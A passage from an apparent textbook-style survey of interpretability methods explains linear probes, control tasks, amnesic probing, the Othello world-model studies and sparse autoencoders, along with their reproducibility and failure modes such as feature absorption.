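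Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes in their original form. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random parts of speech to words, much as Hewitt and Liang did. Others now design controls to test a particular alternative explanation. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Position therefore can't be the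 whole explanation for the probes' scores, which a control that gave each word a random label could not have shown.

### Removing what the probe found

Even a probe that passes every control might detect information that the network never uses. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by deleting the information and checking whether the network got worse at its task. They tested six grammatical and semantic properties in BERT, a language model that predicts words from the surrounding text.

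Their procedure trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from every activation, trains a new probe on the result, and repeats until no probe does noticeably better than guessing. If the direction w has length 1, removing it means replacing h with h − (w · h)w. In the earlier example, desperation lay along (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and the activation was (3, 0, 3), so the desperation reading was 3. Removing that direction leaves (1, −2, 2) and lowers the desperation reading to 0. But the reading for fear, which lay along (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), also falls, from 3 to 0.33. If the network then performed worse, the cause might be the loss of information about fear.

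Elazar and colleagues therefore added two checks. They removed the same number of random directions to measure the damage from any removal of that size. They also gave BERT back the correct label for the removed property and retrained its final step. If performance recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage. The table shows four of the six properties. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because its input in this experiment included the word it had to predict.

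| Property | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Beginning of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The result for parts of speech is convincing because removing them did far more harm than removing random directions, and giving the labels back restored performance. The result for grammatical relations is not convincing. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Giving the relations back raised accuracy only to 73.8%, so the procedure had also removed other information.

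A probe could read phrase beginnings from BERT, but BERT did no worse without this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The result also depends on the task. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 0.3. And because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can read, the information might have remained in BERT in another form.

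Elazar and colleagues conclude more generally that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the network, but this depends on how one scores the probes. If we rank the six properties by how far the probe beats guessing, instead of by raw accuracy, the rank correlation with the damage from removal is about 0.77. This doesn't show that probes measure importance, since there are only six properties and the procedure also removed the most directions for the properties whose loss did the most damage. Still, the result for phrase beginnings is better evidence than the lack of correlation for a gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses.

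*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites neuroscience research on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. An observer with access to thousands of recordings can combine signals that no later part of the brain combines. Decoding also does not show which cells matter. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode features of a task after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to those features.

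Hu and colleagues now treat the distinction between information that can be decoded from a network and information the network uses as a basic principle of interpretability. They recommend removing or changing the decoded information to see whether later computation changes as expected. Amnesic probing is an early example of this approach.

### The Othello network

The best-known study that combines probes with interventions is of the Othello network mentioned earlier. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move turns over any enemy discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "E3", with no board, rules or colours. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only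 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left every game that began with one of the four opening moves out of the training data, so the network can't simply have memorised sequences.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%. A probe that correctly identified which squares were occupied but assigned colours at random would have an error rate of about 24%, so the linear probes had learned little about colour. Nonlinear probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%.

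*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, computed the board state. Li and colleagues had partly answered this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, where the error stayed at about 26%. This shows that the probe could not compute the board from the information about the moves that an untrained network preserves, but with the trained network it could still have done the last step of the calculation.

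Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found what that step probably was. When they labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white labels.

The choice of labels matters because a linear probe may be unable to compute one set of labels from another. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. No weighted sum of m and t can be high for both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and low for both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a linear probe can't compute the colour from them. But |m + t| is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one, and a probe with two hidden units can compute that.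 A nonlinear probe can therefore classify discs as black or white accurately even if the network never represents those colours.

Both groups also checked whether the network used the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 if they had not changed. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors against 2.59). Nanda and colleagues instead added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and got 0.10 errors. They got 0.02 when they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc.

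The network therefore uses information about the board when it predicts moves. These experiments are less decisive about whether it represents discs by colour or as "mine" and "yours", because on any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. The intervention with the nonlinear probe worked even though its labels were probably not the ones the network uses. The case for "mine" and "yours" rests more on two other findings: one direction works whichever colour is about to move, and some attention heads attend only to one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a neuron that tracks the squared distance between two objects. We could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second might be more natural for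 a network that computes gravity.

*MetaOthello* (2026) gives another reason not to equate a feature with the exact direction a probe finds. It studies networks trained on several versions of Othello, and uses a probe trained on the classic game to change a network's representation of the board in a variant. This worked about as well as using the variant's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. So intervening on a direction can change the network's behaviour even if other directions would also work, or if another direction better describes what the network does.

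The Othello interventions also changed several layers at once. Li and colleagues explain that after an edit to only one layer, later layers can still use earlier information about the original board. In one example, the flipped disc reverted to its original color in the layer after the first edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes that controlling such a representation can require changing several layers, even if one layer may be enough to read it. The state of a square is therefore more like a series of related directions, one in each layer, than a single item.

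Each test changed one square and compared the predictions with the legal moves on a board that differed only in that square. The low error rates are some evidence that the squares are separable, because they suggest that the other squares kept their normal effects. However, many squares don't affect which moves are legal at a given moment, so the test would miss changes to them.

Late in the game, the network may have more than one way to find legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct moves from an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. Perhaps the network uses a shortcut when few squares are empty. Yet changing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves to match, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the intervention. This shows that the board representation can affect the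 prediction. But if a shortcut was also available, we still don't know how much the representation contributed to the original prediction, which resembles the problem of Clouseau's two beliefs.

### When does a decoded state count as a representation?

Yetman discusses three conditions, proposed by the philosopher Harding in 2023, that require more than an accurate probe. A pattern of activations represents a property in a given task only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. BERT's activations carry information about where phrases begin, but the experiment in which BERT could see the word gives no evidence that BERT uses it. The Othello network plausibly meets all three conditions, since its activations can stand for a board that differs from the real one, and it then chooses moves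 based on that board.

A probe's errors are not necessarily the network's. If a probe classifies an occupied square as empty, the network may represent the board incorrectly, or the probe may have decoded the network's activations incorrectly. We can start to distinguish these cases by checking whether the network's moves fit the board the probe decoded.

Yetman keeps the requirements of information and use but drops misrepresentation. A driver whose map of Toronto is wrong about everything except the highways can do very well by staying on them, and a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. Yetman concludes that correct or incorrect representation does not by itself explain success or failure. Yetman instead requires that the information enable behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, across tasks, and that the internal state play a causal role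 in producing that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as sufficient for representation but does not claim they are necessary.

Behaviour alone would not be enough on this view. Someone who finds her way to a school from an unfamiliar street might have a map in her head, or she might just turn right at every corner until she gets there. To tell which, we have to look inside, and Yetman defends probes followed by interventions as a way to do this.

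The defence begins by comparing the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, and if a small linear probe can extract some information, a much larger network can as well. This is a good argument that a network could learn to use the information, but a weak one that it has learned to, because its later layers have fixed weights and may not use what the probe extracts, just as BERT's final step seems not to use phrase beginnings. Evidence that the network uses the information has to come from the intervention.

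Yetman answers the objection about correlated properties by arguing that not every correlation is spurious. For example, cells in the early visual cortex respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain processes their activity as information about objects. The reply is fair if the correlation holds wherever the system operates. It is a weaker defence of the truth probes, which failed when the statements contained a "not".

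Neither set of conditions requires a representation to be discrete. Harding recognises that one pattern of activations may carry several contents, and she proposes a control for interventions. After changing the information about one property, the researcher checks whether probes for other properties still produce roughly the same outputs. If the output for another property changes more than that, Yetman says, the two properties may share a vehicle, but the pattern can still count as representing both. Passing Harding's control would still leave some doubt, because it compares probe outputs before and after the change, and the network's later layers may use the activations differently from the probes.

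## What does a sparse autoencoder recover from a language model?

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to label. In the Othello network, linear probes did badly on "black" and "white" and very well on "mine" and "yours", so a researcher with the wrong labels could have missed the representation. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns its units, called latents, by reconstructing the language model's activations. People or other language models then propose a meaning for each latent based on the texts that activate it.

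### Rebuilding an activation

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a simple version. The language model's weights stay fixed. An encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each latent:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ).

Each row of Wₑ holds one latent's encoder weights, b_d and bₑ are learned constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x, but most of the values in f should be zero for any given activation, which makes f a sparse code. A decoder rebuilds the activation from this code:

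x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent, and researchers call the whole set of columns a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and constants to lower the average of this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the decoder's reconstruction is from the activation. The rest of the loss is an L1 sparsity penalty, which grows with the latents' values and is weighted by λ. Every column of W_d must have length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the values tiny and the columns long.

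Suppose that activations have three numbers, that the constants are zero, and that training has produced four latents.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Computer code | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Email | (−1/4, −1/4, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Desperation | (3/4, 3/4, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) |

For the activation (2, 2, 3), the encoder gives 0 for French, 0 for code, 2 for email and 3 for desperation. The decoder then computes

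2 × (0, 0, 1) + 3 × (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) = (2, 2, 3),

which rebuilds the activation exactly from two latents. But 2 × French + 2 × code + 3 × email also gives (2, 2, 3), with no desperation at all. The latent values add up to 7 in that version and only 5 in the other, so the penalty favours the desperate email.

The encoder weight for desperation on the third number is zero, because email raises that number too. Real autoencoders also learn encoder weights that differ from the latents' directions, and Bricken and colleagues found that this helps to distinguish similar latents. It doesn't always work, and in the example a purely French activation (1, 0, 0) produces a value of 1 for French but also 0.75 for desperation.

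The penalty also makes the values slightly too small. If λ is 0.1, lowering the email value from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. A variant called TopK avoids this by keeping only the k largest values for each activation and setting the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on the size of the values. With k = 2, it would keep the 3 and the 2 in the example. But k is the same for every activation, however many features the text involves.

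### Why sparsity might undo superposition

If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, then solving for the features in an activation involves more unknowns than equations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that we may be able to recover them anyway, because superposition works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If a network does use superposition, a few features should be enough to describe any one activation, and we can search for a set of directions that makes such short descriptions possible.

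This reasoning assumes that features are directions and that they add linearly. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, features with strengths x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, … produce the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. If two features together did not produce their sum, the autoencoder would need another latent for the combination. The features must also be rarely active. A feature active on nearly every token would incur the penalty on nearly every token, so the trained autoencoder would tend to represent it badly.

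Even if all of this holds, the network may not use the shortest description. Suppose a network represents "green" and "square" as perpendicular features, each with strength 1. Two latents that match these features have values that add up to 2. A single latent for green squares, halfway between the two directions, reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by learning Olah's local code, with one unit per coloured shape, even though the network uses the semi-local code.

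Bricken and colleagues faced this problem with real text. In one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics. They accept that the penalty may be partly responsible but suspect that the network has some such features. A separate feature for "the" in physics would let the network predict physics nouns more sharply than it could by adding the predictions for "the" and for physics.

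*Towards Monosemanticity* deliberately uses a fairly weak method, because more powerful algorithms might recover features that the language model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so a layer of the model could plausibly extract the same features. Like Yetman's argument about small probes, this doesn't show that the model actually uses the information, only that it could. The autoencoder's training loss doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't measure what later layers do with an activation.

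### Testing whether latents have single meanings

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

One of the autoencoder's latents responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent were. The share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its value was above 5. Most of the weak activations were therefore not on Arabic script, but they were far from random, since 25% is about 190 times the base rate. The latent was also inactive on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different latent was active. No neuron matched the latent, and the one whose activity was most similar responded to a mixture of languages other than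 English.

Arabic script is an easy case because a computer can recognise it. To judge less obvious latents, one of the researchers rated a mixture of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He proposed a meaning for each and scored it out of 14 for how confident he was, how specific the meaning was, and how well it fitted both the text and the words the unit made more likely to come next. He saw examples from the whole range of activation values, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if we look only at its strongest activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis about the unit's meaning. The difference is large, but it comes from one rater and 162 units, and the researchers had excluded the roughly 11% of latents that were never or almost never active.

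Rating thousands of latents by hand would take too long, so Bricken and colleagues automated the work. Anthropic's Claude 2 read up to 49 examples showing how active a latent was on each token and wrote a short description of the latent. In a new conversation, it used the description to predict the latent's activations on about 60 other examples. A latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons.

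In another test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which words a latent or neuron would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful evidence because the autoencoder was not trained on the language model's output. Claude was given some of the promoted words when it wrote the descriptions of both latents and neurons, but the test used other words.

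The latents might still reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To check, the researchers randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of the new latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The richer latents therefore depend on the model's training.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, May 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with an average of fewer than 300 active per token. In the largest, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were. The figure of twelve million interpretable features probably comes from this count, which includes every latent that was active at least once, whether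 or not anyone has confirmed its meaning.

Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated how well the text at about 1,000 activations of each of four latents fitted that latent's description, on a scale from 0 to 3. The strongest activations all fitted well, but the fit got worse as the activations got weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked these four latents because they were easy to describe, but 100 random latents were also significantly easier to interpret than 100 random neurons.

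Some of the most convincing tests in *Scaling Monosemanticity* used examples written to separate rival descriptions of a latent. One latent was active on a misspelt variable name in Python but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it did not represent spelling mistakes in general. Nor was it limited to spelling mistakes in code, since it was also active on division by zero. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

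### The coffee latent and the coffin

Open collections of autoencoders now let outsiders repeat such tests. One of them, Llama Scope, has about 32,000 latents for each of the 32 layers of Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used it in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* to check how well labels written by OpenAI's model o4-mini describe what latents respond to.

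Some latents matched their labels, such as one in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. But a latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", so it responded to "coffin" as well as "coffee". A latent labelled as being about Morocco responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Another, labelled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

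Ronge and colleagues argue that latents like these undermine the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts. This is a fair criticism of the labels, but a latent for "coff" may still be a real feature with a single meaning, which is about spelling. In Williams and colleagues' terms, the researchers would have found the right vehicle and given it the wrong content. The mistake is easy to make because "coffee" is much more common than "coffin", so the few dozen examples given to a labelling model may not include "coffin" at all. The drinks and climate latents are harder to defend this way because their labels have no obvious simple replacement.

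Labels are also a poor guide to how latents differ. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label. The list for cafés and coffee culture, for instance, included "WiFi". If the labels were accurate, each latent should have responded more strongly to its own list than the other four did. This happened for only two of the five lists, and we would expect one by chance.

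The team tested a small number of latents and did not claim that the failures were typical. We can't estimate from their examples what share of labels are wrong, but the examples show that we should test a label on cases chosen to make it fail before relying on it.

A latent may activate weakly for several reasons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that the model may use a feature's strength to express confidence, or that a latent may respond weakly to ideas related to its main one. In either case, the latent could match a feature of the model. But weak activations could also come from interference between features, or from an autoencoder that has not separated the features cleanly, as when the French activation gave desperation a value of 0.75. Ignoring values below a threshold makes latents more specific without increasing the reconstruction error much, which helps if the weak values are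 noise. It does not help when a latent is inactive although its concept is present. The researchers found this failure harder to measure, and it may be more dangerous for someone who wants to monitor a model for desperation.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

The sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations (how much they vary around their average), so up to 35% was missing from the reconstructions. Variance is a crude measure, because the size of one part of an activation doesn't determine how much that part affects the output.

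Bricken and colleagues therefore also measured how much worse their one-layer model predicted text when they replaced the MLP's activations with the rebuilt ones. With 4,096 latents, the damage was 21% of that caused by removing the activations altogether, so they say the latents recover 79% of the MLP's contribution. With 131,072 latents, the share recovered was 94.5%. They consider these percentages too generous, because removing the MLP entirely is an especially harsh comparison. The missing part may also contain a great many rare features, each adding little to the total.

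Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents. So a missing latent is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature. The reconstructed activation may still contain information about the concept, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

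### Do latents make better probes?

Nobody can check a dictionary against a list of the model's true features, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) argues that autoencoders should be judged by how much they help on a practical task. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe that reads a few latents should need less training data, and be less harmed by poor data, than a probe that reads the whole activation.

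They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task they picked the latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear probe on those. They then compared a researcher who could choose among five ordinary kinds of probe with one who could also choose probes on latents. Each researcher chose the probe that did best on one set of held-out data and was scored on another set. Scoring on separate data prevents latents from winning merely because the second researcher had more probes to try.

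With plenty of data, the second researcher chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option made the average result slightly worse. The option didn't meaningfully improve the average when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. The team also compared probes on latents directly with ordinary linear probes. The latent probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

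These results are stronger evidence against using current autoencoders for probing than against treating latents as features. The encoder loses some information when it computes latents from the activation, so a probe on the latents has less information than a probe on the activation. There is also no reason to expect a model to have a single feature for front-page headlines.

Choosing latents by how well they separate labelled examples can pick up accidental correlations, just as training an ordinary probe can. In one task, a probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and the autoencoder had a latent for "mentions of living rooms". But the eight latents whose activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples also included one for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". When Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of the test sentences, the probe did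 slightly better with the living-room latent alone than with all eight.

A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate features, each with a direction and, once someone has labelled it, a proposed meaning. The candidates are usually easier to understand than neurons, and they can include features nobody would have thought to look for. But training rewards short, accurate descriptions of activations, and these descriptions may not divide up the activations the way the network does. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are fundamentally made of features or features are only a convenient way to describe models.

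## Would a second sparse autoencoder find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights. If two autoencoders train on the same activations and learn different latents, the difference must come from the method, because the language model has not changed. That would cast doubt on the claim that a latent is one of the model's own units.

Disagreement between the two autoencoders would not refute the claim, though. The model may have more features than either dictionary has room for, so each dictionary could be a correct but partial list. The units are artifacts of the method only if the two autoencoders have divided up the same information differently, as the local and semi-local codes do for coloured shapes. Agreement isn't conclusive either. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most, has no random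 starting point and always gives the same directions for the same data, but this consistency doesn't show that those directions are the model's features.

### Different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two training runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

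Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that gives each latent its own partner in the other dictionary and maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

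With nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. The latent paired with it in another dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable latents, which fits the idea that each dictionary is a partial list.

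Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other 95 dictionaries. A latent counted as reappearing if the other dictionary had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about three-quarters of the other dictionaries. Latents reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the results aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, smaller dictionaries and a test that ignored the encoder.

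The unstable latents also mattered less. Switching off a random set of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, which are active less often. This is only partly reassuring for someone who wants to monitor a rare kind of misbehaviour, because a latent that contributes little on average can still matter a great deal in the few texts where it is active. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, against 11% for stable ones, and included "phrase" in 4% of cases, against 32% for stable ones.

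With longer training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The type of autoencoder made more difference. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents per token had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, and it explained 83% of the variance in the activations. A TopK autoencoder with 64 active latents per token explained 89% of the variance, but only 52% of its latents were stable.

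Two dictionaries can also both reconstruct activations well without having the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from Google's model Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents closely matched the other's. For an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens, 29% did.

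Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such dictionaries will converge as data increase if four conditions hold: both autoencoders have the same training objective, the data represent that objective accurately, training comes close to the best possible solution, and all the best solutions have the same directions. Paulo and Belrose blame the failure to converge on training, which can get stuck in any of many local optima. Better training could in principle fix that. But if several sets of directions are equally good, we won't be able to tell which set is the model's own, even with better training or more data.

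### Larger dictionaries

The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for ordinary text encoded in base64. Researchers call this feature splitting.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a sparse autoencoder of any size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. In their first method, they add latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. A latent that makes the reconstruction worse overlaps with what the smaller dictionary already represented,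 and they can swap the overlapping latents instead.

They found both kinds. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latents in a dictionary of 768 had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary also made larger errors on text where this latent was active. Larger dictionaries therefore capture features that smaller ones miss, as well as splitting old latents. This alone doesn't count against the idea that the model has a fixed list of features, because we would expect a small dictionary to leave some out.

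The second method tests whether latents divide further. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary. It used about four latents for each direction. For the Albert Einstein direction, these included latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German and words beginning with a capital E. Many of the 2,304 latents resembled those from ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries often combine simpler features, as when a latent for blue squares replaces one for blue and one for squares.

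The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another. To test whether the parts made sense, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and had it pick the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a general hint such as "science" would often be enough to rule them out.

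A feature can also have parts and still be a unit. A model could have a separate feature for Einstein, which it uses to predict "relativity", and still place it close to the features for scientists and Germans. The emotion vectors for fear and anxiety point in similar directions, but we wouldn't infer from this that fear is made of anxiety.

### How "short" lost its S

In feature splitting, the new latents divide the old latent's cases neatly among themselves. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which one dictionary represents with two latents, one for "L" and one for "l". They consider this fairly harmless. Their paper, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), is mainly about a worse problem, in which a latent seems to represent a general property but doesn't activate in some cases where the property is present.

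Suppose "starts with S" lies along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1). If we ignore everything else about these words, "snake" has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). If two latents match these features, both have the value 1 on "short". But the autoencoder can instead turn the second latent's direction halfway towards the first, to (0.71, 0.71), and represent "short" with that latent alone, at the value 1.41. The reconstruction is still exact, and the latent for "short" has absorbed the "starts with S" feature. Unlike adding a latent for blue squares, this change requires no extra latents, because the word "short" always starts with S.

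Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released. In layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter of "short" and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 normally was on the words that activated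 it, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction.

To find out which latent mattered, the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter and switched off each latent in turn, measuring how much the model favoured S over the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, but switching it off had no effect once they had removed the S direction from it. This is good evidence that the model represents the S of "short" in much the same way as the S of other words, and that the exception comes from the autoencoder.

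Absorption occurred in every autoencoder the team tested, including hundreds released by others. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. The team's measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where a single latent takes over completely.

A second autoencoder might not reveal this problem. Training rewards sparsity in the same way for every seed, so several autoencoders could all learn a latent for "starts with S" that does not activate on "short". Similarly, the desperation latent in every dictionary could fail to activate on the same kind of desperate text, and a researcher who relied on repeatability would miss it.

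### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Another control is to randomise the model's weights, so that it has learned nothing, and check whether the latents look equally good. Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer model and found that most of the richer latents disappeared. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison across a wide range of Pythia models, with several ways of randomising the weights. In many settings, the trained and random models gave similar scores for reconstruction and for how well automatic descriptions fitted the latents.

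The two results may be compatible. A random network still passes on information about which token it is processing, and a latent that responds to a single token is easy to describe. The average description score can therefore be high even if no latent represents anything abstract. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks, as well as measures of how abstract a latent is.

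Repeatability does better on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply at a wide range of cosine thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. So the stable latents in the trained GPT-2 depend on something the model learned, though they could be a distorted version of it, as latent 6510 is.

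### The theory of atomic features

On the most optimistic account of these results, language models have a fixed list of features, and autoencoders have been too small or too sparse to find it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg turn this account into a mathematical theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). Like Elhage and colleagues, they assume that features are directions that add linearly. They also assume that a feature's strength is never negative, that at most K features are active for any text, and that the directions overlap little enough for the strengths to be recovered from the sum.

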